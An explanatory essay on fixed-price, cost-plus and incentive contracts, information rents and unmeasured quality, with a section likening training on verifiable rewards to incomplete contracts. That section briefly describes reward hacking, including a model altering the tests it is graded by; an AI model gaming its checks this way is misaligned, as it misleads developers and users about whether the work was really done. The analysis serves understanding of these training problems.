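# Fixed-Price and Cost-Plus Contracts, Unmeasured Quality, and Training on Verifiable Rewards

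## Two ways to pay a contractor, and the quality that neither pays for

A procurement contract is an agreement to buy work that the seller has yet to do, such as building a ship or running a prison for ten years. Nobody knows exactly what the work will cost, so the two sides have to agree beforehand how the price will depend on the cost. Under a fixed-price contract, the seller receives an agreed sum whatever the work costs, so it keeps any savings. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the costs that the contract allows and adds a fee, so savings go to the buyer. Cost-sharing contracts lie in between, with buyer and seller splitting savings and overruns in a proportion agreed in advance.

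A fixed price gives the seller a strong reason to cut costs, including some that may have paid for quality that could not be specified in the contract. Reimbursing the seller's costs removes the reason to sacrifice that quality, but also the reason to be efficient. Economists have two main theories of this problem. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how a buyer should pay a seller who knows more about its own costs than the buyer does. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked when a government should run a service itself instead of hiring a private firm, using prisons as their main example. AI developers now face a similar problem when they train models on scores calculated by a computer program, because the program checks only part of what users want.

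### One formula for the whole family

Lecture slides from ISEG, the economics and management school of the University of Lisbon, cover all of these contracts with a single payment rule. The buyer reimburses the cost C of the work and adds a transfer

t = a − bC

in which a is a fixed sum and b is a number from 0 to 1. The seller therefore receives C + t = a + (1 − b)C, and after paying its costs it keeps a − bC. The number b is the contract's power: the share of each extra dollar of cost that the seller bears. At b = 1 the seller receives a and nothing else, which is a fixed price. At b = 0 the seller gets C back and keeps a as its fee, which is cost-plus. Economists call a contract "high-powered" when b is close to 1. The background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), expresses the same idea through the share of any overrun that the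 buyer pays, which is 1 − b.

Suppose a caterer expects a wedding dinner to cost 100, and the two sides set a so that the caterer earns a profit of 10 at that cost. That requires a = 10 under cost-plus, a = 60 at b = 0.5 and a = 110 under a fixed price. The caterer then finds a way to do the job for 90.

| Contract | b | a | Caterer's profit at a cost of 100 | Caterer's profit at a cost of 90 | Buyer pays at a cost of 100 | Buyer pays at a cost of 90 |
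|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 100 |
| Cost-sharing | 0.5 | 60 | 10 | 15 | 110 | 105 |
| Fixed-price | 1 | 110 | 10 | 20 | 110 | 110 |

The buyer kept the whole saving under cost-plus and none of it under the fixed price; at b = 0.5 each side gained 5. Overruns are divided the same way. If the dinner costs 110, the fixed-price caterer makes no profit, while the cost-plus caterer still makes 10 and the buyer pays 120.

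Savings usually take effort, and the seller cannot bill for all of it. Suppose this saving of 10 takes the caterer several evenings of haggling with suppliers, which the caterer values at 4. Under a fixed price, the caterer gains 6 overall and does the haggling. At b = 0.5 the caterer gains only 1, and under cost-plus the caterer would lose 4 and so would not haggle. If the caterer valued the evenings at 7, only the fixed price would produce the saving, although the saving would leave buyer and seller together 3 better off under any of the contracts.

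Real contracts are more complicated than the formula but fit it fairly well. The *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation that governs purchasing by US federal agencies, makes fixed-price contracts the default. It allows cost reimbursement only when an agency cannot define its requirements well enough or estimate the cost accurately enough to use a fixed price. Executive Order 14402 of April 30, 2026 strengthened this preference by requiring the head of the agency to approve a written justification for most large contracts that are not fixed-price. The threshold is $100 million at the Department of Defense and $10 million at most civilian agencies, and research and development contracts are exempt.

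The term "cost-sharing" can mislead because federal rules and economists use it differently. A federal "cost-sharing contract" carries no fee and reimburses only part of the cost, so a = 0 and the contractor loses money on the job itself. Economists use the term for something closer to the federal "incentive contract", in which the parties agree on a target cost, a target profit and a rule for adjusting the profit as the actual cost departs from the target. A target cost of 100, a target profit of 10 and an even split of any overrun or underrun give the middle row of the table. The fixed-price version of the incentive contract also has a price ceiling. Once the price reaches it, the contractor bears every further dollar of cost, so b jumps to 1.

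Federal rules ban contracts whose fee is a percentage of the cost. These contracts have a negative b in the formula. With a 10 percent fee, b = −0.1, so the seller earns an extra 1 for every 10 it adds to the cost.

### What the parties can see and what a court can check

None of these payments depends on whether the dinner was any good. A buyer would like to add that condition and often can, for example by requiring four courses or a cake with three tiers. The buyer can make payment depend on such terms because they are verifiable, meaning that an outsider such as a judge can establish whether the caterer met them.

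Other things are observable but not verifiable. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, use the example of a wedding caterer and point out that a judge can determine whether the caterer provided food but not how good the cake was. The hosts, the guests and the caterer all know how good it was, but none of them could prove it six months later to someone who was not there. Hart and Moore distinguish performance within the letter of a contract, which a court can enforce, from performance within its spirit, which a court cannot.

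Noncontractible quality is quality that the buyer values but cannot make a condition of payment, such as the taste of the cake. It includes quality that the buyer doesn't notice at the time, such as the care an electrician takes with wiring that will end up behind plaster.

A contract that leaves such matters open is incomplete, and contracts can be incomplete for other reasons too. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013) observe in *More is Less* that parties often leave out events they could have foreseen and described. Whatever the reason, someone has to decide what happens in the cases the contract doesn't cover. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), in an account of Hart's work, stresses that the right to make that decision is vitally important when a contract cannot cover every contingency.

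The caterer's saving of 10 might have come from haggling over the price of the same ingredients. It might also have come from replacing butter with margarine and fresh fruit with tinned, in a cake that still has its three tiers. The formula contains C but nothing about the cake, so the payment is the same in both cases. On a fixed price, the caterer makes an extra 10 even if the saving made the cake worse.

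Cost-plus removes this temptation by paying for the butter, but it doesn't pay for a good cake. If the caterer bakes the cake badly, the buyer still reimburses the butter, and the fee stays at 10. The contracts differ in who bears the cost of supplying quality: the seller under a fixed price, the buyer under cost-plus, and both when they share costs. The seller doesn't earn more for a better result under any of them.

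The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that a high-powered contract gives the seller an incentive to reduce quality, while a low-powered one encourages high quality because the seller can pass the cost on. The first claim follows directly from the formula. The second needs a further assumption, since at b = 0 the formula leaves the caterer indifferent between butter and margarine. A caterer who cares about reputation, or about the quality of the cakes, will then choose butter because it costs the caterer nothing. But some quality never appears on a bill, such as patience with a nervous host the night before. No contract in the table reimburses the caterer for that effort, including cost-plus.

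### Shading, and what it is not

Shading means lowering noncontractible quality while still meeting the letter of the contract, as with the margarine cake. Hart and Moore use the word more narrowly, for the reduced performance of a party who feels short-changed. In their model, good performance costs the seller no more than grudging performance, so the seller shades out of grievance. Here, a seller may shade only to save money.

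Sellers can disappoint buyers in several other ways, which are worth distinguishing because they leave different evidence. A court can establish a breach of contract. If the contract calls for a cake and the caterer brings none, the buyer can sue and will probably win. Hart and Moore make the same distinction for buyers. A buyer who refuses to make a payment that is due commits a breach, while one who pays slowly may only be shading.

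A seller can also choose only the easy cases. If a city pays a tutoring firm for every pupil who passes an exam, the firm can enrol only pupils who were almost certain to pass anyway. The teaching may be excellent, and the enrolled pupils get at least what the city hoped for, but the firm's selection harms the pupils it turns away.

Falsifying the measure is different again, because the seller corrupts the number that determines payment. A caterer on cost-plus does this by submitting an invoice for twenty kilos of butter after buying ten. *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies* (Bougheas and Worrall, 2001) analyses a related abuse, in which a monopoly pads its costs to increase its reimbursement. When auditing is expensive, the best scheme in its model puts low-cost firms on a fixed price, and they do not pad, while high-cost firms do. This makes sense in terms of b, because a seller who bears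 all of its costs gains nothing by exaggerating them, though it has the most to gain from shading. Raising the power of a contract can therefore reduce padding but increase shading.

An auditor who compares invoices with deliveries can catch the false butter bill but would find nothing wrong with the margarine cake, since the caterer delivered what the contract required and reported its cost truthfully.

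### Training on verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards trains language models on tasks that a program can grade. The model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. During training it generates answers to a prompt, the program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) writes the reward for an output y to a prompt p as r(p, y) = v(p, y), where the verifier v returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A pass might be a match with the known answer to a mathematics problem, or computer code that passes all of its hidden tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the full objective, which amounts to maximising the average score minus a penalty for moving far from the model's starting point. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward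 Model* (2025) traces the method to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its scores from people's preferences, usually through a second model that predicts them. A program is attractive because it checks the work itself. The simulation in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) paid AI agents bonuses for their own unverified claims of success. Their true success rate barely moved, from 0.544 to 0.547, and the bonuses turned the buyer's net gain into a loss.

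A reward of this kind resembles an incomplete contract because it depends only on what an outsider, here a program, can check. People who use a piece of code want it to pass its tests, but they also want to be able to read it and to change it next year. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that verifiable rewards "usually capture only a narrow notion of quality", and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names style and consistency among the things that a developer might want to reward besides correctness. Tests check even correctness only partially, since they can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right, as *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) points out. A complete contract would need a suitable reward for every pair of input and output, which *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) judges infeasible. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*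 (2018) compares in detail the goals that engineering limits keep out of a reward with the terms that enforcement costs keep out of a contract. The likeness is imperfect, if only because a policy doesn't keep any savings as a contractor would, but noncontractible quality has a clear counterpart in unpriced quality, meaning any dimension of an output that users value and the reward does not score. Reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task that the score was meant to check, is closer to the false invoice; a model that alters the tests is an example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* treats incorrect answers that pass the check as the method's only failure mode, which leaves out the counterpart of the margarine cake, code that is correct and passes every test honestly but is very hard to maintain.

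## Why a fixed price is not always best: hidden costs and later changes

Even if quality were never in doubt, buyers would have reasons to choose a contract with weaker incentives than a fixed price. The seller usually knows better than the buyer how cheaply it could do the job, and a fixed price lets the seller profit from that knowledge. The job may also change after the parties sign, and a price agreed for the original job makes such changes harder. Economists have modelled these two problems separately, in both cases leaving quality out.

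### A seller that knows its own costs

The standard model of hidden costs comes from Laffont and Tirole's *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, David Baron and Roger Myerson (1982) had already worked out how to regulate a firm whose costs the regulator didn't know, but the firm in their model couldn't lower those costs. David Sappington (1982) let the firm reduce its costs through effort that the regulator couldn't see, but he considered only payments that vary linearly with cost. Laffont and Tirole also included hidden effort, but they didn't restrict payments to linear ones.

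In the simplified version that the Academy sets out, a government buys a single item, say a bridge, from a single firm. The bridge costs

C = β − e

where β is what it would cost if the firm made no effort to economise, and e is that effort, measured by the dollars it saves. Effort costs the firm's manager ψ(e), which rises faster and faster as the easy savings run out. The government sees C in the accounts but sees neither β nor e. A low C may therefore come from a firm that worked hard or from one that had an easy job. The bridge is the same in both cases, so every dollar of savings is a real saving and never margarine in place of butter. (Laffont and Tirole dealt with unverifiable quality in later work.)

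As before, the government reimburses C and adds a transfer t, which leaves the firm with U = t − ψ(e) once it has counted its effort. The money comes from taxes, and taxes discourage people from working and buying, so each dollar of public money costs society 1 + λ. If the bridge is worth S to the public, the government wants to maximise

W = S − (1 + λ)(C + t) + U = S − (1 + λ)(C + ψ(e)) − λU.

In the second form of the expression, each dollar of profit costs society λ. If λ were zero, profit would only move money from taxpayers to the firm, and the government could give the firm the whole surplus and let it economise as it pleased, as Martin Loeb and Wesley Magat proposed in 1979. The argument doesn't depend on taxes alone, because a planner who gives less weight to the firm's profit than to consumers' gains generally reaches similar results, as Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues point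 out in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory* (1987).

Effort is efficient when the last dollar saved costs the manager exactly a dollar, which means ψ′(e) = 1. A government that knew β could get this effort at no extra expense by offering a fixed price that just covered the firm's cost and effort. A government that doesn't know β faces three constraints. The participation constraint requires U to be at least zero for every type of firm, since a firm can refuse a job that would lose it money. The effort constraint arises because the government can't observe effort and so can't order it. A firm that bears a share b of its costs works until ψ′(e) = b, so it makes the efficient effort only at b = 1. The self-selection constraint applies when the government offers different terms to low-cost and high-cost firms. Because the government can't tell them apart, each firm must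 do best by taking the terms intended for it.

### A worked example

Suppose that, without effort, a low-cost firm could build the bridge for $2 million and a high-cost firm for $2.5 million, and that the government thinks the two equally likely. Effort costs the manager ψ(e) = e²/2, in millions of dollars, so the efficient effort is 1, which saves $1 million and costs the manager $0.5 million. Let λ be 0.25. Assume also that the government wants the bridge whichever firm builds it. Otherwise, it might set a cut-off and go without the bridge when costs are high, as Caillaud and colleagues note.

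A single fixed price has to be at least 2, because a high-cost firm would spend 1.5 on construction and 0.5 on effort. A low-cost firm offered the same price would spend only 1 and 0.5, and would keep 0.5. This is an information rent, profit that the firm keeps because the buyer doesn't know how low its costs could be. (Whether anything similar arises when developers train an AI system is a separate question.)

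The government can reduce the rent by offering high-cost firms a cost target. Suppose it reimburses the actual cost and pays a fee of 0.5 if that cost is no more than 1.5. A high-cost firm must make an effort of 1 to meet the target, which costs it 0.5, so it breaks even. A low-cost firm could accept the same terms and reach 1.5 with an effort of only 0.5, which would cost it 0.125 and leave it 0.375 of the fee. It would gain nothing by going lower, because any further savings would go to the government. Any other offer the government makes to the low-cost firm must therefore leave it at least 0.375. With a fixed price of 1.875, the firm spends 1 on construction and 0.5 on effort, and keeps exactly that amount.

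The rent depends on how much effort the government demands from the *high-cost* firm. If that effort is e_H, the low-cost firm can match it with 0.5 less, so its rent is

ψ(e_H) − ψ(e_H − 0.5) = 0.5·e_H − 0.125.

An easier target needs a smaller fee, which makes the high-cost firm's terms less tempting. At an effort of 1, relaxing the target slightly wastes almost nothing, since the last dollar of savings was costing a dollar of effort anyway. The waste grows as the target gets easier, however, and the government should stop where it balances the saving in rent. With equal odds, that point is

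(1 + λ)(1 − e_H) = λ·0.5, or e_H = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)]·0.5 = 0.9.

The target rises to 1.6 and the fee falls to 0.405. The low-cost firm's fixed price falls to 1.825, and its rent falls from 0.375 to 0.325. If the firm is high-cost, construction and effort together cost 0.005 more than before, but if it is low-cost, the government saves 0.05 in rent.

| Terms offered | Low-cost firm's effort | High-cost firm's effort | Low-cost firm's rent | Average payment | Average cost to society |
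|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus, no fee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.813 |
| One fixed price | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.250 |
| Fixed price or a target of 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 1.938 | 2.234 |
| Fixed price or a target of 1.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.915 | 2.231 |

The last column is 1.25 times the average payment, minus the firm's average profit. Cost-plus eliminates the rent but costs society 25 percent more than the single fixed price, because no firm tries to keep its costs down. The best pair of offers improves on the single fixed price by less than 1 percent. These proportions depend on the figures chosen. If four firms in five were low-cost, the government would pay the rent much more often, and the best e_H would fall to 0.6.

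### The menu

The firm chooses from a menu of two offers. The low-cost firm takes the fixed price, while the high-cost firm takes terms that require less effort. Those terms could also be an ordinary cost-sharing contract with b = 0.9, under which a high-cost firm would again choose an effort of 0.9. But a low-cost firm that took this contract would keep 90 percent of its cost advantage, or 0.45, so the target limits the rent better when there are only two types.

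With a continuous range of types, this drawback disappears. Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarise their earlier result in those terms: the best way to share overruns is linear. Each firm announces the cost it expects, and its announcement determines both a lump sum and the share b of any overrun that it will bear. That share is

b = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)]·[F(β)/f(β)]·ψ″(e)

where F(β) is the probability that a firm's type is below β, and f(β) is the density of types at β. Asking less effort of firms at β wastes something only on those firms, but it lowers the rent of every cheaper firm, which is why F stands over f. No firm is cheaper than the cheapest, so F is zero there and b is 1, a fixed price. The Academy compares this with James Mirrlees's theory of income tax, in which the ablest earner should face a marginal rate of zero.

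For every other firm, b is below 1, though it can remain well above 0. In the example, if β were equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3, b would fall from 1 for the cheapest firm to 0.8 for the most expensive. The model therefore gives little support to pure cost-plus contracts. It does imply that high costs don't necessarily mean the contract is badly designed, since the buyer may be accepting some waste to pay less rent.

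The more the buyer knows about the firm's costs, the weaker the case for this compromise. The Academy mentions two ways to learn more, auctioning the contract and comparing the firm with similar ones, and both should move contracts closer to a fixed price. Offering the same menu each time is also best only if the buyer can commit to it from the start. A firm that takes the fixed price reveals that its costs are low, so a buyer who can rewrite the terms next year will be tempted to offer it less. Laffont and Tirole went on to study what happens when the buyer can't commit.

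### How simple a menu can be

To offer a menu with a separate contract for every possible cost, the buyer must know how likely each cost is. William Rogerson (2003) asked how much a buyer would lose by offering only two contracts, a fixed price and plain reimbursement. He assumed that every cost in the range was equally likely and that the cost of effort was quadratic, as in the example. Under these assumptions, the two contracts always give the buyer at least three quarters of the full menu's gain over plain reimbursement.

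The assumption about likelihoods matters. Chu and Sappington, in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, repeated the exercise for a family of distributions in which high costs can be more or less likely than low ones. Their buyer wants only to pay as little as possible, which amounts to a very large λ. In one of their cases, the range of possible costs is ten times the net saving from efficient effort, and a firm has a one in sixteen chance of being in the cheaper half of that range. Rogerson's menu then secures less than 20 percent of the possible gain. Most firms have high costs, so they accept a fixed price only if it is very high, which gives the few low-cost firms a windfall. If the buyer sets a low price, most firms choose reimbursement and make no effort to cut costs.

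Replacing the fixed price with a cost-sharing contract raises the figure in this case to more than 80 percent. The cost share is the same for every firm that takes the contract, so the menu still has only two items. Chu and Sappington prove that this menu secures at least 73 percent of the gain for every distribution in their family, and almost 90 percent when all costs are equally likely and the range of costs is wide.

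A buyer may also not know how burdensome the seller finds effort. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, shows that a menu letting the seller choose between a fixed price and cost reimbursement then minimises the largest expected payment the buyer might have to make. A cautious buyer might therefore choose Rogerson's menu, even though the buyer could do better on average with more information.

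Regulators have tried such menus. According to the Academy, some in the United States let firms choose between a price cap, which works much like a fixed price, and cost reimbursement. Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018) traces the British approach to a version of the model with a continuous range of contracts.

### French buses

The theory is hard to test because efficient firms will tend to choose fixed prices if firms can choose their own contracts. American telephone companies under price caps charged lower rates and earned higher profits than those under cost-based regulation, which the Academy considers consistent with the model. But the companies under price caps may have been more efficient to begin with.

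French cities offer a better test. Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, studied 59 urban transport networks from 1985 to 1993, for a total of 531 annual observations. The networks served areas with more than 100,000 inhabitants, excluding Paris, Lyon and Marseille. In each one, a local authority owned the buses and set the fares and capacity, while a single operator ran the service under either a fixed-price or a cost-plus contract.

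Gagnepain and Ivaldi argue that cities used the contracts they did for historical reasons. Authorities renewed contracts automatically before 1993, and only 1.1 percent of arrangements switched type during the period. A statistical test found no significant difference in underlying efficiency between the operators on the two contracts, but one of the parameters that separates the groups is more than twice its standard error, so the test may not rule out a difference. A menu of contracts would have drawn the efficient operators to the fixed price, but Gagnepain and Ivaldi's estimates imply a higher average inefficiency under fixed prices (about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1) than under cost-plus (0.21).

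Labour made up more than half of operating costs, and operators knew much more than the authorities about how well their drivers worked. Gagnepain and Ivaldi therefore treat labour efficiency as the operator's hidden information. In their model, an operator needs exp(θ − e) times the efficient amount of labour, where θ is its inefficiency and e is the effort its managers put into training and supervising drivers. They assume that managers make no effort under cost-plus contracts, but under fixed-price contracts increase their effort until further savings aren't worth it. They then estimate the cost of running a network together with the spread of θ.

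In the raw data, average costs were 30 percent higher under fixed-price contracts, a gap due to differences in scale, according to the paper. For a network of average size paying average wages and prices, the estimated average cost is 3.968 francs under a fixed price and 4.125 under cost-plus, a ratio of 0.96. The 16 networks with the least waste all had fixed-price contracts, and their costs were about as low as they could be. The next 21, all but four of them on cost-plus, had costs around 4 percent above the minimum, although their underlying inefficiency was about the same on average as that of the first 16. In the worst 20 networks, divided almost equally between the two contracts, inefficiency was so high that even a fixed price didn't eliminate it.

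The saving of 4 percent is less certain than it looks. The assumption that managers under cost-plus make no effort largely determines whether the result is a saving, and the data determine how large it is. Gagnepain and Ivaldi also measure output by the number of seats and the distance they travel, so if an operator saved money by tolerating rude or late drivers, the saving would appear in the estimates as efficiency.

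They also estimated λ by finding the cost of public money that would explain each city's fares. The estimates averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.73. In the bridge example, a λ of 0.40 would lower the high-cost firm's effort from 0.9 to about 0.86. They assumed that the authorities set fares to maximise social welfare, which fits poorly with their own view that the same authorities did not choose contracts that way. They acknowledge that the estimates are probably biased.

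Gagnepain and Ivaldi used these figures to compare the actual contracts with the best ones a regulator could have written. The cost-plus contracts did worse than any of the optimal contracts. The fixed-price contracts did better than the best an uninformed regulator could achieve, but worse than the best a fully informed one could. They took this to suggest that regulators need better information to use fixed prices well. The bridge example also shows the value of information, since a government that knows β can set a fixed price that leaves no rent.

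### Projects that change after signing

Laffont and Tirole's model assumes that the bridge does not change, but real construction projects often do. Bajari and Tadelis (2001) built a different theory of contracts around such changes in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*. A full design is expensive to produce, so the buyer may start with an incomplete one and have to renegotiate when the gaps appear. This can happen even if nobody is hiding a low cost when the parties sign.

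Suppose a contractor renovating an old school opens a wall and finds rotten beams. Under a cost-plus contract, the school tells the contractor to replace them and pays the bill. Under a fixed-price contract, the agreed price was based on sound beams, so the two sides have to negotiate a new one. The school can't easily bring in a competitor because the contractor is already on site, and the contractor knows more about what the extra work will cost. The dispute can delay the whole project and may lead the school to give up a worthwhile change.

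The choice then depends on how many changes the parties expect. If a fixed price saves 6 on the renovation, after allowing for the contractor's effort, and each renegotiation costs the two sides 2 in delay and argument, the fixed price is better with two changes and worse with four. A buyer can reduce the number of changes by paying for a more thorough design, which is cheap for a standard garage but very expensive for a hospital. Bajari and Tadelis therefore conclude that cost-plus suits more complex projects. The federal rule that allows cost reimbursement when an agency can't define its requirements follows the same reasoning.

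This theory may also explain why buyers so often choose either a fixed-price or a cost-plus contract, although Laffont and Tirole's model recommends something in between for most firms. A contract that splits overruns equally would halve the incentive to economise, and the parties would still have to renegotiate the target cost whenever the design changed. Standard American construction contracts can instead combine the two extremes, with a fixed price set by competitive bidding and cost-plus payment for major changes. *Construction Contracts* (Chakravarty and MacLeod, 2006) extends Bajari and Tadelis's approach to terms of this kind.

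Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2004), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, analysed bids for highway repair contracts and found that the costs of changing a contract later significantly affected what firms bid. A buyer can therefore pay for changes both through a higher bid and in the later negotiations.

In both theories, the buyer has no reason to worry about shading. Laffont and Tirole's buyer gives up some efficiency to avoid overpaying for a bridge that will be equally good whoever builds it, and the school wants to be able to change its plans without a dispute. A navy that reimburses a shipyard's costs may have either motive, so its choice of contract is not evidence that it expected a fixed price to produce a worse ship.

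## When quality cannot be written into the contract

The navy may also fear that a fixed price would get it a worse ship. Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *Provision of Quality and Power of Incentive Schemes in Regulated Industries*, extended their model to quality that a court cannot verify, and they returned to it in chapter 4 of *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). They found that the fear of lower quality justifies weaker incentives for some goods but not others.

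When quality is verifiable, the buyer can simply pay for it. Ovaere (2017), in *Cost-Efficiency and Quality Regulation of a Public Utility*, describes rules of this kind for electricity networks, whose regulators can measure power cuts. The network bears a share b of its costs, as before, and also receives a share b_q of the value V that consumers place on each extra unit of quality. It therefore improves quality until

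b_q·V = b·C′(q)

where C′(q) is the cost of one more unit. If the two shares are equal, they cancel out, and the network stops when a further unit would cost as much as consumers think it is worth. Norway sets both shares at 0.6.

If quality is noncontractible, b_q and the left side of the equation are both zero. Any b above zero then gives the network an incentive to cut quality as far as it can. At b = 0, the network is indifferent to quality, just as the cost-plus caterer was indifferent between butter and margarine.

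### Judging quality before or after paying

Economists call a product a search good if buyers can judge its quality before they pay, and an experience good if they learn its quality only by using it. Passengers can see from the dock whether a ferry is clean, but they find out how well the crew handles rough weather only at sea.

Laffont and Tirole point out that current sales provide no information about the quality of an experience good. The government therefore has to encourage both thrift and quality through the cost rule alone. A higher b encourages thrift but discourages quality, so the more the public cares about quality, the lower the best b. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that this result depends on an impatient manager, who cares mainly about current profit and doesn't worry about losing passengers next year.

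For a search good, better quality attracts more buyers, so the government can use sales as a measure of quality and reward the firm for selling more. Suppose cleaning the ferries properly costs $10,000 a month and attracts 2,000 extra passengers, whom the firm can carry at no further cost. Under a fixed price, the firm bears the whole $10,000, so a reward of $5 per extra passenger covers the cleaning. At b = 0.5, the firm bears half, so $2.50 is enough. Because the government can adjust the reward to suit any b, it can choose b based on costs and rents, as in the bridge example.

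The government has to understand demand to set the reward correctly. Ticket sales may rise because the ferries are cleaner or because a factory has opened across the water, and the firm is likely to know which. Bravo (2022) builds on Laffont and Tirole's quality model and assumes that the demand for quality depends on something only the firm observes.

Concern for quality can still affect the best b indirectly, by changing how much the government wants the firm to produce. Suppose the firm supplies Q units and its effort e takes e dollars off the cost of each one. The earlier formula for the best cost share then becomes

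b = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)]·[F(β)/f(β)]·ψ″(e)/Q.

When Q is larger, weak effort wastes money on more units, so the government accepts more rent to avoid the waste. In the earlier example with costs spread evenly between 2 and 3, b was 0.8 for the most expensive firm at Q = 1. For the same firm, b rises to about 0.87 at Q = 1.5 and falls to 0.75 at Q = 0.8.

If cleaner ferries attract so many passengers that the government wants more sailings, concern for quality moves the best contract towards a fixed price. But if cleaning mainly makes each sailing more expensive, the government may want fewer sailings, which moves the best contract towards cost-plus. Laffont and Tirole call quantity and quality net complements in the first case and net substitutes in the second. According to Ovaere, the results of Lewis and Sappington (1992) depend on the same distinction.

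A government that orders a single bridge or warship has no sales figures on which to base the contractor's reward, even if it can judge quality well. Much of procurement therefore resembles the experience-good case.

### Future sales

A seller who expects to stay in business has more to lose from poor quality. Suppose good ingredients add 10 to the cost of a wedding dinner, while a bad dinner would cost the caterer 8 in lost profit on later bookings. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that the caterer gives to future profit, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as present profit. Cheap ingredients gain the caterer 10b now and lose it 8δ later, so it will buy the good ones as long as

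10b ≤ 8δ.

A caterer who values the future as much as the present (δ = 1) will avoid margarine at any b up to 0.8. If δ is 0.5, the limit is 0.4. If the caterer is about to retire and δ is 0, any b above zero leads to margarine. Laffont and Tirole likewise find that a higher discount factor raises the power of the best contract for an experience good.

The prospect of future sales gives sellers a reason to maintain only the quality that customers eventually discover and can trace back to them. It gives an electrician little reason to take care with wiring behind plaster, because the wiring may not fail until after the electrician has retired.

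*Dynamic Regulation of Quality* (Auray, Mariotti and Moizeau, 2007) studies maintenance with lasting effects on quality. If a regulator hires a succession of operators who know more than it does, it may even demand excessive quality to reduce their rents.

### Tasks that compete for attention

In the discussion so far, quality has suffered because it costs money. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that it can also suffer because it takes attention. They begin with the dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

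In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The list of efforts is t, which costs the worker C(t) and is worth B(t) to the employer. The employer sees only noisy signals of t, and pays a fixed sum plus an amount that depends on the signals, with a weight α on each. Because the noise makes pay uncertain and the worker dislikes risk, the employer chooses the weights to maximise

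B(t) − C(t) − ½·r·αᵀΣα

knowing that the worker will then choose whatever t suits the worker best. Here r measures the worker's dislike of risk and Σ describes the noise, so the last term is the cost of making the worker bear that risk.

An employer can't usefully tie pay to a task it can't measure at all, but it can encourage that task by paying less for the others, since the worker then gives up less by turning to it. This leads to Holmstrom and Milgrom's general condition that the case for paying for one task weakens as the tasks competing for the worker's attention become harder to measure. In some cases, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if output is easy to measure and the worker would respond strongly to being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that Laffont and Tirole's work on quality helps to explain the use of cost-plus contracts in procurement.

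A smaller example without risk shows what "compete" means here. Let e be a seller's effort to cut costs and q its effort on quality, and let the two together cost the seller

½(e² + q² + 2γeq).

If γ is positive, the tasks are substitutes: a head chef who spends the day looking for cheaper suppliers can't also watch the ovens. If γ is negative, they are complements, as when a chef who plans the work carefully wastes fewer ingredients and also burns fewer cakes. Each unit of e saves a dollar, of which the seller keeps b. Nobody pays for q, but the seller has its own motive for quality, such as pride or reputation, worth k per unit. The seller then chooses

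e = (b − γk)/(1 − γ²) and q = (k − γb)/(1 − γ²).

The table gives the results for k = 0.6.

| Power b | Cost-cutting effort, substitutes (γ = 0.5) | Quality, substitutes | Cost-cutting effort, complements (γ = −0.5) | Quality, complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 1.07 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 1.73 | 1.47 |

(For substitutes at b = 0, the formula would make e negative, so the seller makes no effort to cut costs and sets q equal to k.)

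Raising b from 0.5 to 1 reduces quality from 0.47 to 0.13 when the tasks are substitutes, but increases it from 1.13 to 1.47 when they are complements. The contract and the seller's concern for quality are the same in both cases.

Suppose now that each unit of quality is worth v to the buyer. Counting the savings and the value of quality, minus the cost of effort, the best power is

b = 1 − γ(v − k).

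The difference v − k is the part of quality's value that the seller doesn't already take into account. If it is zero, a fixed price is best whatever the sign of γ. With γ = 0.5 and k = 0.6, the best b is 0.8 if v is 1, and 0.5 if v is 1.6. Once v reaches 2, the buyer should offer no reward for savings, which corresponds to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. If the tasks are complements and v exceeds k, the formula gives a b above 1, so a buyer choosing among ordinary contracts should offer a fixed price. A buyer therefore can't decide whether to weaken the incentive to save just by knowing that quality is very important.

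Quality often takes both attention and money. If each unit of q also costs c dollars, the seller bears cb of that, and

q = [k − (γ + c)b]/(1 − γ²).

A fixed price then improves quality only if the tasks help each other enough to outweigh the expense, which requires γ to be below −c. Economists have found both effects in other models. Ovaere cites Kidokoro (2002), who found that a price cap lowers the quality that depends on investment but raises the quality that depends on effort. In *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly*, Hiriart and Thomas (2015) consider a firm that could cause large losses to third parties, and a regulator that can't observe how much the firm spends on prevention. They conclude that incentives to cut costs and to invest in safety are always compatible in that setting.

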